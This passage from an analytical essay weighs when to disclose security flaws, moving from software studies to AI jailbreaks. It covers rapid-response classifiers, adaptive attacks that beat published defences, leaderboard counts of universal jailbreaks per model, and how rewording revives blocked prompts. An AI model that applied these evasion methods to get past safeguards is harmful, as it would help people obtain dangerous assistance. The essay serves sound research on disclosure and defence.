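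As a compromise, some developers had published fixes but kept quiet about their importance. Tarreau said he removed unneeded details from the notes that accompany his changes. Yves-Alexis Perez, in a message that Greg KH quotes, objected that this also hides security fixes from people who build products on the software, who then miss some of them. Outsiders can also work out a fix's importance for themselves, as happened with Linux in 2026. After a vulnerability nicknamed Copy Fail was published, Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes were incomplete. He posted a further patch openly and told only a closed group of Linux security engineers how serious the problem was. An outsider noticed the patch, understood what it meant and published that without waiting for the group, which ended the embargo. Kuan-Ting Chen had independently reported the same vulnerability nine hours after Kim.

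Openwall normally counts a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository. It has made exceptions for recent kernel flaws when the patch does not look like a security fix. Language models can now read every patch cheaply as it appears, so fewer security fixes are likely to go unnoticed.

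## When publishing a flaw protects more people than it exposes

The kernel developers who gave up long embargoes in 2026 did so because they believed somebody else would soon find the same flaws. The usual case for publication combines this premise with three others, which are that publicity makes the developer fix the flaw sooner, that users who hear of it can protect themselves, and that other developers learn to avoid the same mistake. Publication can be right even if some of these premises fail. When criminals are already using a flaw, for example, it matters much less whether other developers learn from it. Economists and computer scientists have tested parts of all four premises, almost entirely on conventional software and mostly with data from before 2017.

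### What attackers know, and how soon

If attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy mainly keeps their victims from learning about it. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for such cases in records that the antivirus company Symantec collected from 11 million Windows computers. They listed malicious files that exploited publicly known vulnerabilities, then searched the download history for earlier copies of the same files. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks went on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. The true average is probably higher, because the records began only in February 2008.

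Thousands of vulnerabilities were disclosed in the same four years, so 18 is a small number, but it is also an undercount. The method could not detect attacks through web pages and missed most of those hidden in documents, so it did not find 24 cases that Symantec's own analysts had reported. Attacks using 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure.

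For a flaw that attackers don't yet have, the risk depends on how soon they will find it, and two studies from 2017 gave very different rates of rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 vulnerabilities that a private research group had found and exploited over 14 years. Such data are rare, and according to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), a news item about the report, hardly anyone knew how long secret vulnerabilities last or how many of them other people find. Ablon and Bogart found that others had made public under 1 per cent of the group's vulnerabilities after 90 days and about 5.7 per cent after a year. On average, a vulnerability and the attack built on it survived for 6.9 years.

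Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) estimate in *Taking Stock* that 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered within a year. They counted rediscoveries among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from the records of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. For Android, the rate reached 20 per cent within 90 days. A researcher weighing a 90-day embargo would want to know whether the chance of rediscovery is 1 in 100 or 1 in 5.

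Both figures may be right for the flaws each study examined. The group Ablon and Bogart studied wanted attacks that would last, so it had reason to prefer flaws that other people would overlook. Their count also left out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, as an attacker would. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at popular products that many people search for flaws, often for a bounty, so duplicates were likely. But their rate may be too low for a flaw that stays secret for a year, because developers usually fixed the reported flaws well before then, after which nobody could rediscover them. Both studies also predate the language models that led to Linux maintainers receiving duplicate reports within days.

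Even a rate of 20 per cent may not justify disclosure. Rescorla's 2004 paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared two histories of a vulnerability. In one, a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the vendor, which announces it together with a fix. Attackers then target everyone who has not installed the fix, and Rescorla called the cost of these attacks C_pub. In the other, an attacker finds it first and uses it quietly until someone notices, at a cost of C_priv. The vendor then announces it, and attacks on unpatched users follow as before, adding C_pub.

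A researcher who finds the vulnerability before anyone else can start the first history or say nothing. Disclosure costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody ever finds the vulnerability again, and C_priv + C_pub if an attacker does. If p is the probability of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected harm only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Rescorla assumed that every rediscoverer is an attacker, which favours disclosure, but the condition is still hard to meet. If p is 20 per cent, the secret attacks must do more than four times as much harm as the public ones. If p is 5.7 per cent, they must do more than 16 times as much. These are yearly rates, so they are too low for a product that stays in use for a long time. Others had made roughly 40 per cent of the RAND vulnerabilities public by the end of the 14 years, and even at that rate secret attacks must do one and a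 half times as much harm as public ones. That looks unlikely for most flaws, given Bilge and Dumitras's evidence that secret attacks usually hit few computers. It is more likely if harm means more than the number of victims, since secret attackers tend to pick valuable targets.

If attackers already have the vulnerability, p is 1 and disclosure is the better choice, even if they have done little harm so far. The rule therefore depends heavily on how confident the finder can be of having found the flaw before attackers did. When the rule favors secrecy, it rules out even telling the vendor, and so rules out coordinated disclosure as well as full disclosure. Few people on either side of the software security debate have wanted to go that far.

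The weak point in Rescorla's argument is p, the probability that someone else will independently find the same flaw. Rescorla assumed that researchers find vulnerabilities in random order, each as likely as the next, which makes overlap rare when there are many to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), a mailing-list thread named after his paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience the bugs he found were very often ones that other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

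### Pressure on the developer

Rescorla left embarrassment out of his calculation. He knew of no good data showing that it led vendors to write more secure software, and of some anecdotes suggesting that it did not. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) later studied a narrower question in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to estimate how disclosure changed the time vendors took to release patches. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release an outstanding patch at any given moment. Vendors also released patches faster for severe flaws and for flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed, and open-source vendors were faster than the rest.

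This is good support for the premise, but the flaws were not chosen for publication at random. A finder who hears that a patch is nearly ready may feel free to publish, which would make publicity look more effective than it is.

A faster fix also has to outweigh the extra attacks in the meantime. If the chance of a patch is the same every day, multiplying that chance by 2.5 cuts the average wait from, say, ten months to four. Total attacks before the fix then fall only if publication multiplies the attack rate by less than 2.5. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on the vulnerabilities they followed increased by 2 to 100,000 times after disclosure, and the number of different malicious files using each vulnerability grew by 183 to 85,000 times.

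Those multiples probably overstate the general effect of publication. The "before" figures count downloads of a malicious file, while the "after" figures count detections by antivirus software, so part of the jump comes from the change of measure. The sample also contains only vulnerabilities that attackers had been using in secret, often sparingly to avoid losing them. Once such a vulnerability is public, those attackers have no reason to hold back, and everyone else can copy them. Even so, a 2.5-fold gain in patching speed would offset the true increase in most cases only if that increase were a very small fraction of the measured one.

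Attackers also react before publication. Bilge and Dumitras report that in the two weeks before a vulnerability was disclosed in 2011, someone sent the file used to break into the security company RSA to 15 organisations, apparently to get as much as possible out of it while it still worked. Some buyers of secret attacks pay the sellers in instalments that stop when a patch appears. Early disclosure therefore reduces the income of people who deal in secret flaws, a benefit that does not show up in a count of attacks after publication.

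The developer may respond to the prospect of publication as much as to publication itself. In a formal model from 2004, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu concluded that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was best for society, and that a well-chosen deadline could push vendors to deliver patches sooner. But Bilge and Dumitras mention two game-theoretic analyses that reached opposite conclusions on whether patches would promptly follow disclosure. If a deadline works, it gives users some of the speed of full disclosure without exposing them during the wait. The 45-day and 90-day rules are based on this reasoning.

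### Warning the users

A user who learns of an unfixed flaw can switch off the affected feature, block the route an attacker would take, or stop using the product. The objection to publishing is that attackers read the same warning and usually act faster.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how attackers responded to disclosure using honeypots, computers put on the internet as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are fairly easy to tell from normal traffic. They collected data from 14 honeypots in nine separate weeks between November 2002 and December 2003 and matched the traffic to 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from a public database. At any moment, each vulnerability was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

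In a simple before-and-after comparison that used still-secret vulnerabilities as the control group, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day and a later patch removed 0.48. In a regression that also controlled for the date and the honeypots' location, publication added 0.11 attacks a day and a patch added another 0.17. When Arora, Nandkumar and Telang accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, public but unpatched vulnerabilities drew the most attacks and secret ones the fewest. Publication increased attacks under every method. The effect of a patch is much less certain, because the methods disagree on whether it increases or reduces attacks.

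Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a vulnerability was made public with a patch, compared with 40 days when it was made public without one. A developer therefore can't fix widely installed software in complete secrecy, and some of the exposure that people blame on publication would have come with the patch anyway.

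The study has serious limits. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities during the period. Honeypots attract crude, automated attacks and miss those aimed at a particular organisation. They also record attempts without showing whether they would have worked on a real user who had read the warning and taken precautions. The study therefore gives only a rough measure of the harm from publication and does not measure the benefit to users.

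The amount of detail disclosed also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares full disclosure of vulnerabilities with more limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems. The total volume of attacks was the same under both, according to a summary of the study on the course page for Temple University's *MIS 9003*. Full disclosure concentrated the attacks earlier in a vulnerability's life, and they died away sooner.

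Whether earlier attacks are worse depends on how quickly users act. An older study by Hilary Browne and colleagues, which Rescorla cites, found that the total number of incidents grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. The sample was very small, but if the pattern is about right, half of the first year's attacks happen in the first three months, and a user who takes that long to install a patch misses half of its protection for that year. Browne and colleagues also found relatively few intrusions when attackers had only a description, and far more once they had a ready-made tool. This supports publishing the warning and withholding the working code.

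Many users are slow to patch for understandable reasons. Bilge and Dumitras cite estimates that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms, and that more than 10 per cent of security patches contained bugs. Companies with paid security staff also struggle to keep up. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study in which attackers exploited vulnerabilities faster than defenders patched them in about nine of 15 months. The timing of exploit code could give either side the advantage. The premise therefore holds best for organisations that can act on a warning within days, and poorly for households that will never read it.

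### Learning from other people's mistakes

In the 2004 mailing-list thread, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security told Rescorla that the good part of finding vulnerabilities comes later, when the security community learns from its mistakes and works out general solutions. A flaw known only to its finder and one vendor can't contribute much to that learning.

Rescorla doubted that the effort was making software any better. If researchers were using up the vulnerabilities in a product, they should find fewer of them as time went on. In the simplest model he used, a product starts with N vulnerabilities and the rate of discovery at time t is

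rate = N × b × e^(−bt)

where b measures how quickly people find them. The curve falls steeply if b is large and hardly at all if b is small. A flat curve would mean that the supply is practically endless, so that removing one vulnerability makes no noticeable difference to the attackers' chances. It would also mean that p, the chance of rediscovering any particular one, is very low. Rescorla found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. There was a decline for Red Hat Linux 6.2, but other factors might have explained it.

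Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on one system. Rescorla had relied on a public database with unreliable dates. Ozment and Schechter went through the source code of the OpenBSD operating system by hand to establish when each vulnerability was introduced and when it was fixed. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the version they started from, and at least 61 per cent of the code in the latest version was unchanged from that starting version.

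Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old vulnerabilities were becoming rarer. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, but it contradicts the idea of an endless supply. However, they could not measure how hard people were looking, so a loss of interest in old code would have produced the same decline in reports. They also counted some bundles of related flaws as one, which may have made the decline look steeper.

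The researchers chose OpenBSD because its developers were unusually careful about security. If its security had not improved, they expected that less carefully developed systems would not improve either. Since it did improve, the result can't be generalized to less careful developers. It also mainly shows that repairing vulnerabilities leaves fewer of them, which would also happen if the developer repaired them quietly.

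Evidence that developers learn to avoid new mistakes is thinner. Code added in OpenBSD 2.4 had 21.4 reported vulnerabilities per million lines within four years of release, compared with between 0 and 7.9 for code added in releases 2.6 to 3.0. This drop is consistent with learning, but the OpenBSD team had renamed many files in two of the later releases, and the method counted renamed files as new code, which lowered the measured density. The fourth premise is therefore plausible, but it rests largely on the experience of people in the field. It also doesn't require publishing a flaw before it is fixed, because developers can learn just as much from it afterward.

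### Swire's model

The law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why sensible people hold opposite views on secrecy. He separated two effects of any disclosure, the help it gives to attackers and the help it gives to defenders. Depending on the size of each, a case falls into one of four groups:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
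|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: the information is already available or of little use, so disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose, because designers and users will improve the defence |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: disclose to those who can use it for defence, and weigh the risk of leaks |

Open-source programmers say there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers say loose lips sink ships. In Swire's model, each slogan is right under its own assumptions. Programmers assume that attackers learn little from disclosure and that it prompts defenders to act, while soldiers assume that the enemy learns a lot and that publication does nothing to strengthen their own side.

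Swire then found that a hidden defence's effectiveness depends on five things: how well it stops the first attack, how many attacks there are, how much an attacker learns from each one, how freely attackers communicate, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. A pit covered with leaves works well against the first intruder but badly against the hundredth if earlier ones got away and told their friends. Attackers can try the same trick on mass-market software thousands of times at almost no cost, study their own copy at home and share what they learn online. Swire therefore expected secrecy to work less well for computers than for physical defences, especially for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption.

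Swire's model is useful for sorting disagreements, but it has no scale for comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, and a flaw can move from one group to another. A newly found flaw with no fix and no other finder is close to the military case. If criminals start to use it, disclosure teaches them little and helps users a lot, so the flaw moves towards the open-source case. A vulnerability in a component that many companies share belongs for a while under information sharing, which is roughly how coordinated disclosure treats it. Which case applies therefore depends on facts about the particular flaw, some of which the finder may not have.

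### An invented example

With numbers, the trade-off becomes easier to see. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that a flaw attracts 2 attacks a month while it is secret and 30 a month once it is public, and that these attacks stop when the fix comes out. Another 12 attacks then hit users who install the fix late. The total harm is

harm = (attacks per month × months until the fix) + 12

If the finder tells the developer and never publishes, the developer takes 12 months to fix the flaw. If the finder publishes at once, the developer rushes out a fix in one month. Under a three-month embargo, the developer meets the deadline. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a flaw that attackers already use in 15 secret attacks a month.

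| | 2 secret attacks a month | 15 secret attacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, fix after 12 months | 2 × 12 + 12 = 36 | 15 × 12 + 12 = 192 |
| Immediate publication, fix after 1 month | 30 × 1 + 12 = 42 | 30 × 1 + 12 = 42 |
| Three-month embargo, fix on time | 2 × 3 + 12 = 18 | 15 × 3 + 12 = 57 |

At 2 secret attacks a month, the embargo is best and immediate publication is worst. Immediate publication overtakes secrecy above 2.5 secret attacks a month and the embargo above 10, so at 15 it is best and secrecy is worst. The embargo beats secrecy whenever there are any secret attacks, because it leaves nine fewer months for them.

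Much of the advantage of immediate publication depends on the assumption that it makes the fix arrive 12 times sooner. With the 2.5-fold effect that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured, the fix would take about 4.8 months instead of 12, and the total would be 30 × 4.8 + 12 = 156 attacks. That is far more than under secrecy at the lower attack rate, but still somewhat fewer at the higher one. The embargo would then have the fewest attacks in both columns, provided that its deadline still got the fix out in three months.

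If the developer misses the deadline, the finder publishes anyway, and the fix follows a month later, the total at the lower rate is 2 × 3 + 30 × 1 + 12 = 48, which is worse than any of the three original plans. At the higher rate it is 87. This is why Project Zero allows 14 days of grace. But if a finder grants extra time to everyone, developers soon learn that they can ignore the deadline, and the fix drifts back towards taking 12 months.

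The 12 late attacks don't affect the ranking because they are the same in every case. In practice, there would probably be more of them if the finder published working code, and most would disappear if the developer could update every copy at once, as the operator of a hosted AI model can.

The most important number is the rate of secret attacks, which is hard for the finder to estimate. The developer may have logs that would help, though Bilge and Dumitras found that secret attacks typically go on for months before anyone notices them. A finder who sees signs of an attack in progress has good reason to shorten the embargo. Without such signs, the finder has to guess how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. Published estimates of the chance of rediscovery within 90 days range from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent.

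## Where flaws in AI models differ from flaws in software

The estimates of rediscovery, patching speed and attack rates that a finder might consult all come from conventional software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against assuming that conclusions about software also hold for AI. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its text generator GPT-2, when both supporters and critics of the delay were borrowing arguments from software security.

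Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication adds to attackers' abilities with how much it adds to defenders'. For each group, they consider whether its members would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends this range to less skilled people. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

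Software does well on these last points, because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, much as critics had complained about Hobbs in the 1850s.

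Shevlane and Dafoe thought that a lot of AI research resembles the locks, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. Grover's developers found that the fake news articles it generated that got past its detector stayed harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Screening telephone calls would also require surveillance and flag some innocent conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. They left out other benefits of open science, which might still justify publication.

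They were discussing the misuse of AI research, such as a propagandist using a text generator, rather than flaws in a model. A jailbreak is partly like each. The developer can change the failed safeguard centrally, as the owner of a website can. But if the attacker gets help with a crime, the victims are outsiders who may have no way to protect themselves. This weakens the argument that a public warning lets people take precautions. The argument is stronger for prompt injection, because a user who hears of the flaw can take steps such as stopping an assistant from reading strangers' emails.

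### Whether a developer can fix a jailbreak

Google has said that programmes for disclosing jailbreaks are not the right solution, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote this statement in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and counter that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both would benefit from better reporting channels.

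Experimental evidence supports their reply. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that attackers would eventually get past any safeguard, and measured how well a developer could recover. They tested six known kinds of jailbreak on three models, each protected by a classifier that checked incoming prompts. For each kind, the defender saw as few as one successful example. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and harmless prompts.

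Retraining the classifier with one example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the machine-written variations. Without them, about 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded after retraining, compared with 1.3 per cent with the full set. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. A simpler defence that looked for telltale patterns in the text also did well against attacks of the same kind, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered versions than the classifier did.

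These results come from a benchmark with a fixed set of altered attacks, whereas real attackers would keep adjusting theirs until something worked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the response works might design attacks to evade it. The method also works only if the developer notices successful jailbreaks, and some attacks will succeed before the fix arrives. Those early successes may be acceptable when the model only swears, but much less so when a single answer could help someone make a weapon.

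A year later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested related defences much harder. They attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks to each one. Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks. One of these had let through 2 per cent of a standard set of attacks but let through 96 per cent of the adjusted ones, and the other two failed every time or nearly every time. Four more were classifiers, at least three of them trained on known attacks. The adjusted attacks got past three of the four more than 90 per cent of the time and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time. The automated attack could see each classifier's confidence score, which most real attackers can't, but human contestants also got past the classifiers hundreds of times.

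Nobody retrained the defences after the new attacks got through, so this was not a test of rapid response. But it suggests that a retrained classifier will work only until somebody seriously tries to get around it. The developer then has to notice the new attack and retrain again.

Google and its critics may therefore mean different things by a "fix". Blocking one jailbreak and its close variants can be quick, but making a model resist the next one takes longer. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated work on layered defences. They also found that a new model can improve in one area but not in others. An expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none of these, but in the other four areas they tested,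 it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

A newer model can also be more vulnerable to attack than the one it replaces. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), two families of attack succeeded in 2.72 per cent of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against the newer Fable 5.1.

It is also hard to tell whether a fix to a model has worked. Many software flaws produce the same result every time someone triggers them, but a model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports a test in which a model answered each jailbreak prompt ten times and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. A developer who tries a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal therefore has little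 evidence that the model will keep refusing it.

None of these repairs requires publication. The defender in Peng and colleagues' study needed a working example of each attack, which a finder can send privately. A public announcement that a jailbreak exists, without the prompt, would give the developer nothing to train on.

### Whether defenders need public attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. They had usually tested against a fixed set of prompts that had worked on older models, or against standard automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used far more computing power and tuned several kinds of automated attack to each defence. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Their success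 rate was above 90 per cent against most of the defences. In a selected set of cases, one automated method succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

In these cases, published attack prompts mostly gave defenders false confidence, although researchers who publish such prompts often say that defenders need them for testing. Failing a public test set shows that a defence needs work, but passing is only weak evidence that it is effective, especially if its inventors trained it on similar prompts.

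The case for publishing attack methods and results is stronger. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their findings would have been more dangerous, because people would have kept deploying defences that only appeared to work. They say their attacks carefully applied existing ideas, so attackers probably learned less than defenders did. But Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the cost of their attacks, and it is unclear how many real attackers could afford them.

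The value of publishing an attack also depends on who the defender is. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are often the defenders most likely to reach a finding on their own. They can employ skilled attackers and give them full details of a safeguard. A small firm that buys a ready-made filter probably can't, and it might never learn that the filter is weak unless somebody publishes the result. The firm could learn this from the attack's success rate and a general description of the method, without a collection of working prompts.

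MELON, one of the 12 defences, gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps a defence. It relies on a check that attackers are supposed not to know about. An automated attack got past it 76 per cent of the time without being told how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time when given the full published design. Hiding the design would have stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded against the published version. This fits Swire's expectation that hidden defences do badly when attackers can easily try again.

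### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested how well leading models resist widely known techniques. They collected 67, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums, with a few of their own. They usually adapted a technique instead of copying its wording, because they expected developers to have blocked the best-known prompts. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, they tried 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester.

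They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The table gives the results for the four companies' newest models in July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
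|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Checked against human judgement, the automated graders missed about 24 per cent of successful attacks but counted only 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate enough to be useful.

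A model with a zero in the table may still be insecure, because the researchers excluded attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which *The Attacker Moves Second* found very effective. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a family of fixed attacks almost never worked on Fable 5, but attacks that used feedback or persuasion sometimes did and accounted for 97 per cent of the confirmed jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

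People who favour publication can point to the two models that resisted every combination of techniques tried. Their developers could study the same public techniques as everyone else. FAR.AI adds that the defences the weaker models lack are also public, so the other companies could copy them. The leaderboard may push those companies to do so by naming the models that failed.

People who favour secrecy can point to the other two models. Most of these techniques were public, yet two large companies were still selling models vulnerable to hundreds of combinations of them. Publicity had evidently not been enough to get the problem fixed. An attacker who fails against one model can try another, so a public technique remains dangerous as long as any capable model is vulnerable to it.

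The results can't settle the argument because they compare companies rather than disclosure policies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger safeguards may come from public attacks, private testing, greater spending or some mixture of these. Separating the causes would require knowing which attacks each company trained against and how it learned of them.

The leaderboard does bear on rediscovery, one premise of the software debate. About 6 per cent of random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, so an attacker trying them at random could expect to find a substitute for a known jailbreak after about 16 tries. Two people searching this way would rarely find the same jailbreak, because there are more than 100 million combinations. Rescorla's p, the chance that someone finds a particular flaw again, would therefore greatly understate the danger here. The chance that someone finds any jailbreak that does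 the same job is a more useful figure.

Hiding one jailbreak for a weak model protects almost nobody, and neither does blocking that one alone. Secrecy is worth more for a model that resisted all 1,500 combinations, because working jailbreaks for it are scarce. The fact that a model already has hundreds of jailbreaks may not justify publishing another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against a similar justification, that another group will soon publish the same research anyway. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

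### How long a public jailbreak keeps working

The most detailed figures on this are old and come from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The paper tested prompts from the main groups of jailbreakers on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and measured how often the model answered questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

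| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | Question alone | With an average jailbreak | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because the list included fairly mild ones, such as requests for legal or financial advice. The jailbreak prompts still worked on the June version, but most no longer worked by November, when an average jailbreak was less effective than asking directly. The November model refused simple arithmetic if the question came with one of the old prompts. OpenAI had apparently added something that recognised the prompts, whatever the user was asking for.

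This made the block easy to evade. Automatic rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3 per cent to as much as 38.8 per cent, and the rate for the most effective prompt from 47.7 to as much as 85.7 per cent. Beating the original prompt's success rate usually took fewer than ten attempts. Three jailbreaks from smaller groups still worked more than 80 per cent of the time without any rewording. The users of 28 accounts also kept updating their prompts for more than 100 days. One highly effective prompt had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time.

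Newer evidence is less direct. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studies how to detect jailbreaks as the popular ones change. It uses votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate which prompts people would have tried each day and to identify when a prompt went viral. Votes measure a prompt's popularity, not whether it works, but popularity matters here because a jailbreak that still works does less harm once people lose interest in it.

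FAR.AI's results suggest that the distinction between a prompt and the idea behind it still mattered in 2026. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to do poorly, but adapted versions of the same techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two models. A published prompt may therefore soon stop working, while the method could remain useful for years. This reverses the usual assumption that a description is safer to publish than a working artifact, at least for readers skilled enough to apply it. For everyone else, the prompt is more dangerous in the days before the developer blocks it.

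### Transfer between developers' models

A software flaw usually affects products that share the same code, but a jailbreak can work on models whose developers share none. Shen and colleagues tried prompts written for ChatGPT on four models from other developers, and the most effective prompt for each succeeded between 91 and 97 per cent of the time. The average prompt was less effective. On Google's PaLM 2, it succeeded 55.5 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 52.8 per cent of questions the model answered without a jailbreak.

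*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports how 3,212 prompts performed on twelve models. Of these, 151 (4.7 per cent) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 215 worked no more than one time in ten on any model. The results for the remaining 89 per cent varied more with the model or with chance. A reliable jailbreak was more likely to carry over between models built on the same base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains further for a particular use.

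A universal jailbreak that works on both companies' assistants, as in the earlier example of Alder and Birch, is therefore possible but probably not typical. A finder can't tell whether a jailbreak transfers without testing it on the other model, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that the other model is safe. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent information internally. If that is right, a jailbreak is most likely to transfer to models that resemble the one already broken.

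Attack techniques may carry over between models better than exact prompts do. FAR.AI found that some techniques raised success rates fairly consistently across Grok, Gemini and the five areas of harm, while others raised them in some cases and lowered them in others. So even if a published prompt fails on a second company's model, an attacker may be able to adapt its method.

### Open-weight models

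The operator of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, check prompts and answers with separate classifiers, and block accounts that misuse the model. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and keep them. The developer can train a safer version but can't recall the old one, and anyone running a copy can leave out the classifiers. Timm and colleagues note that someone running a copy can also interfere directly with how the model produces its answers, which a customer of a hosted model normally can't do.

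FAR.AI's researchers used such a copy, a jailbroken version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to draft the harmful requests for their tests and to write sample answers. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because hosted models often refused. These uses were legitimate, but a criminal with the same files could use them just as freely.

Old software also stays in use for years after a patch comes out, but the person who hasn't installed the patch is usually the potential victim and would benefit from installing it. With a jailbreak, the person who keeps the old copy may be the attacker, who has good reason not to update and won't be persuaded by publicity about the flaw.

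Attackers may not need jailbreaks for open-weight models, which weakens the case for keeping such jailbreaks secret. Someone with the parameters can often retrain the model until it stops refusing, and some open models barely refused to begin with. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an early open-source model, answered 85.7 per cent of prohibited questions without a jailbreak and 87 per cent with an average one. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model gives attackers almost nothing, though it may warn businesses not to rely on the model's safeguards.

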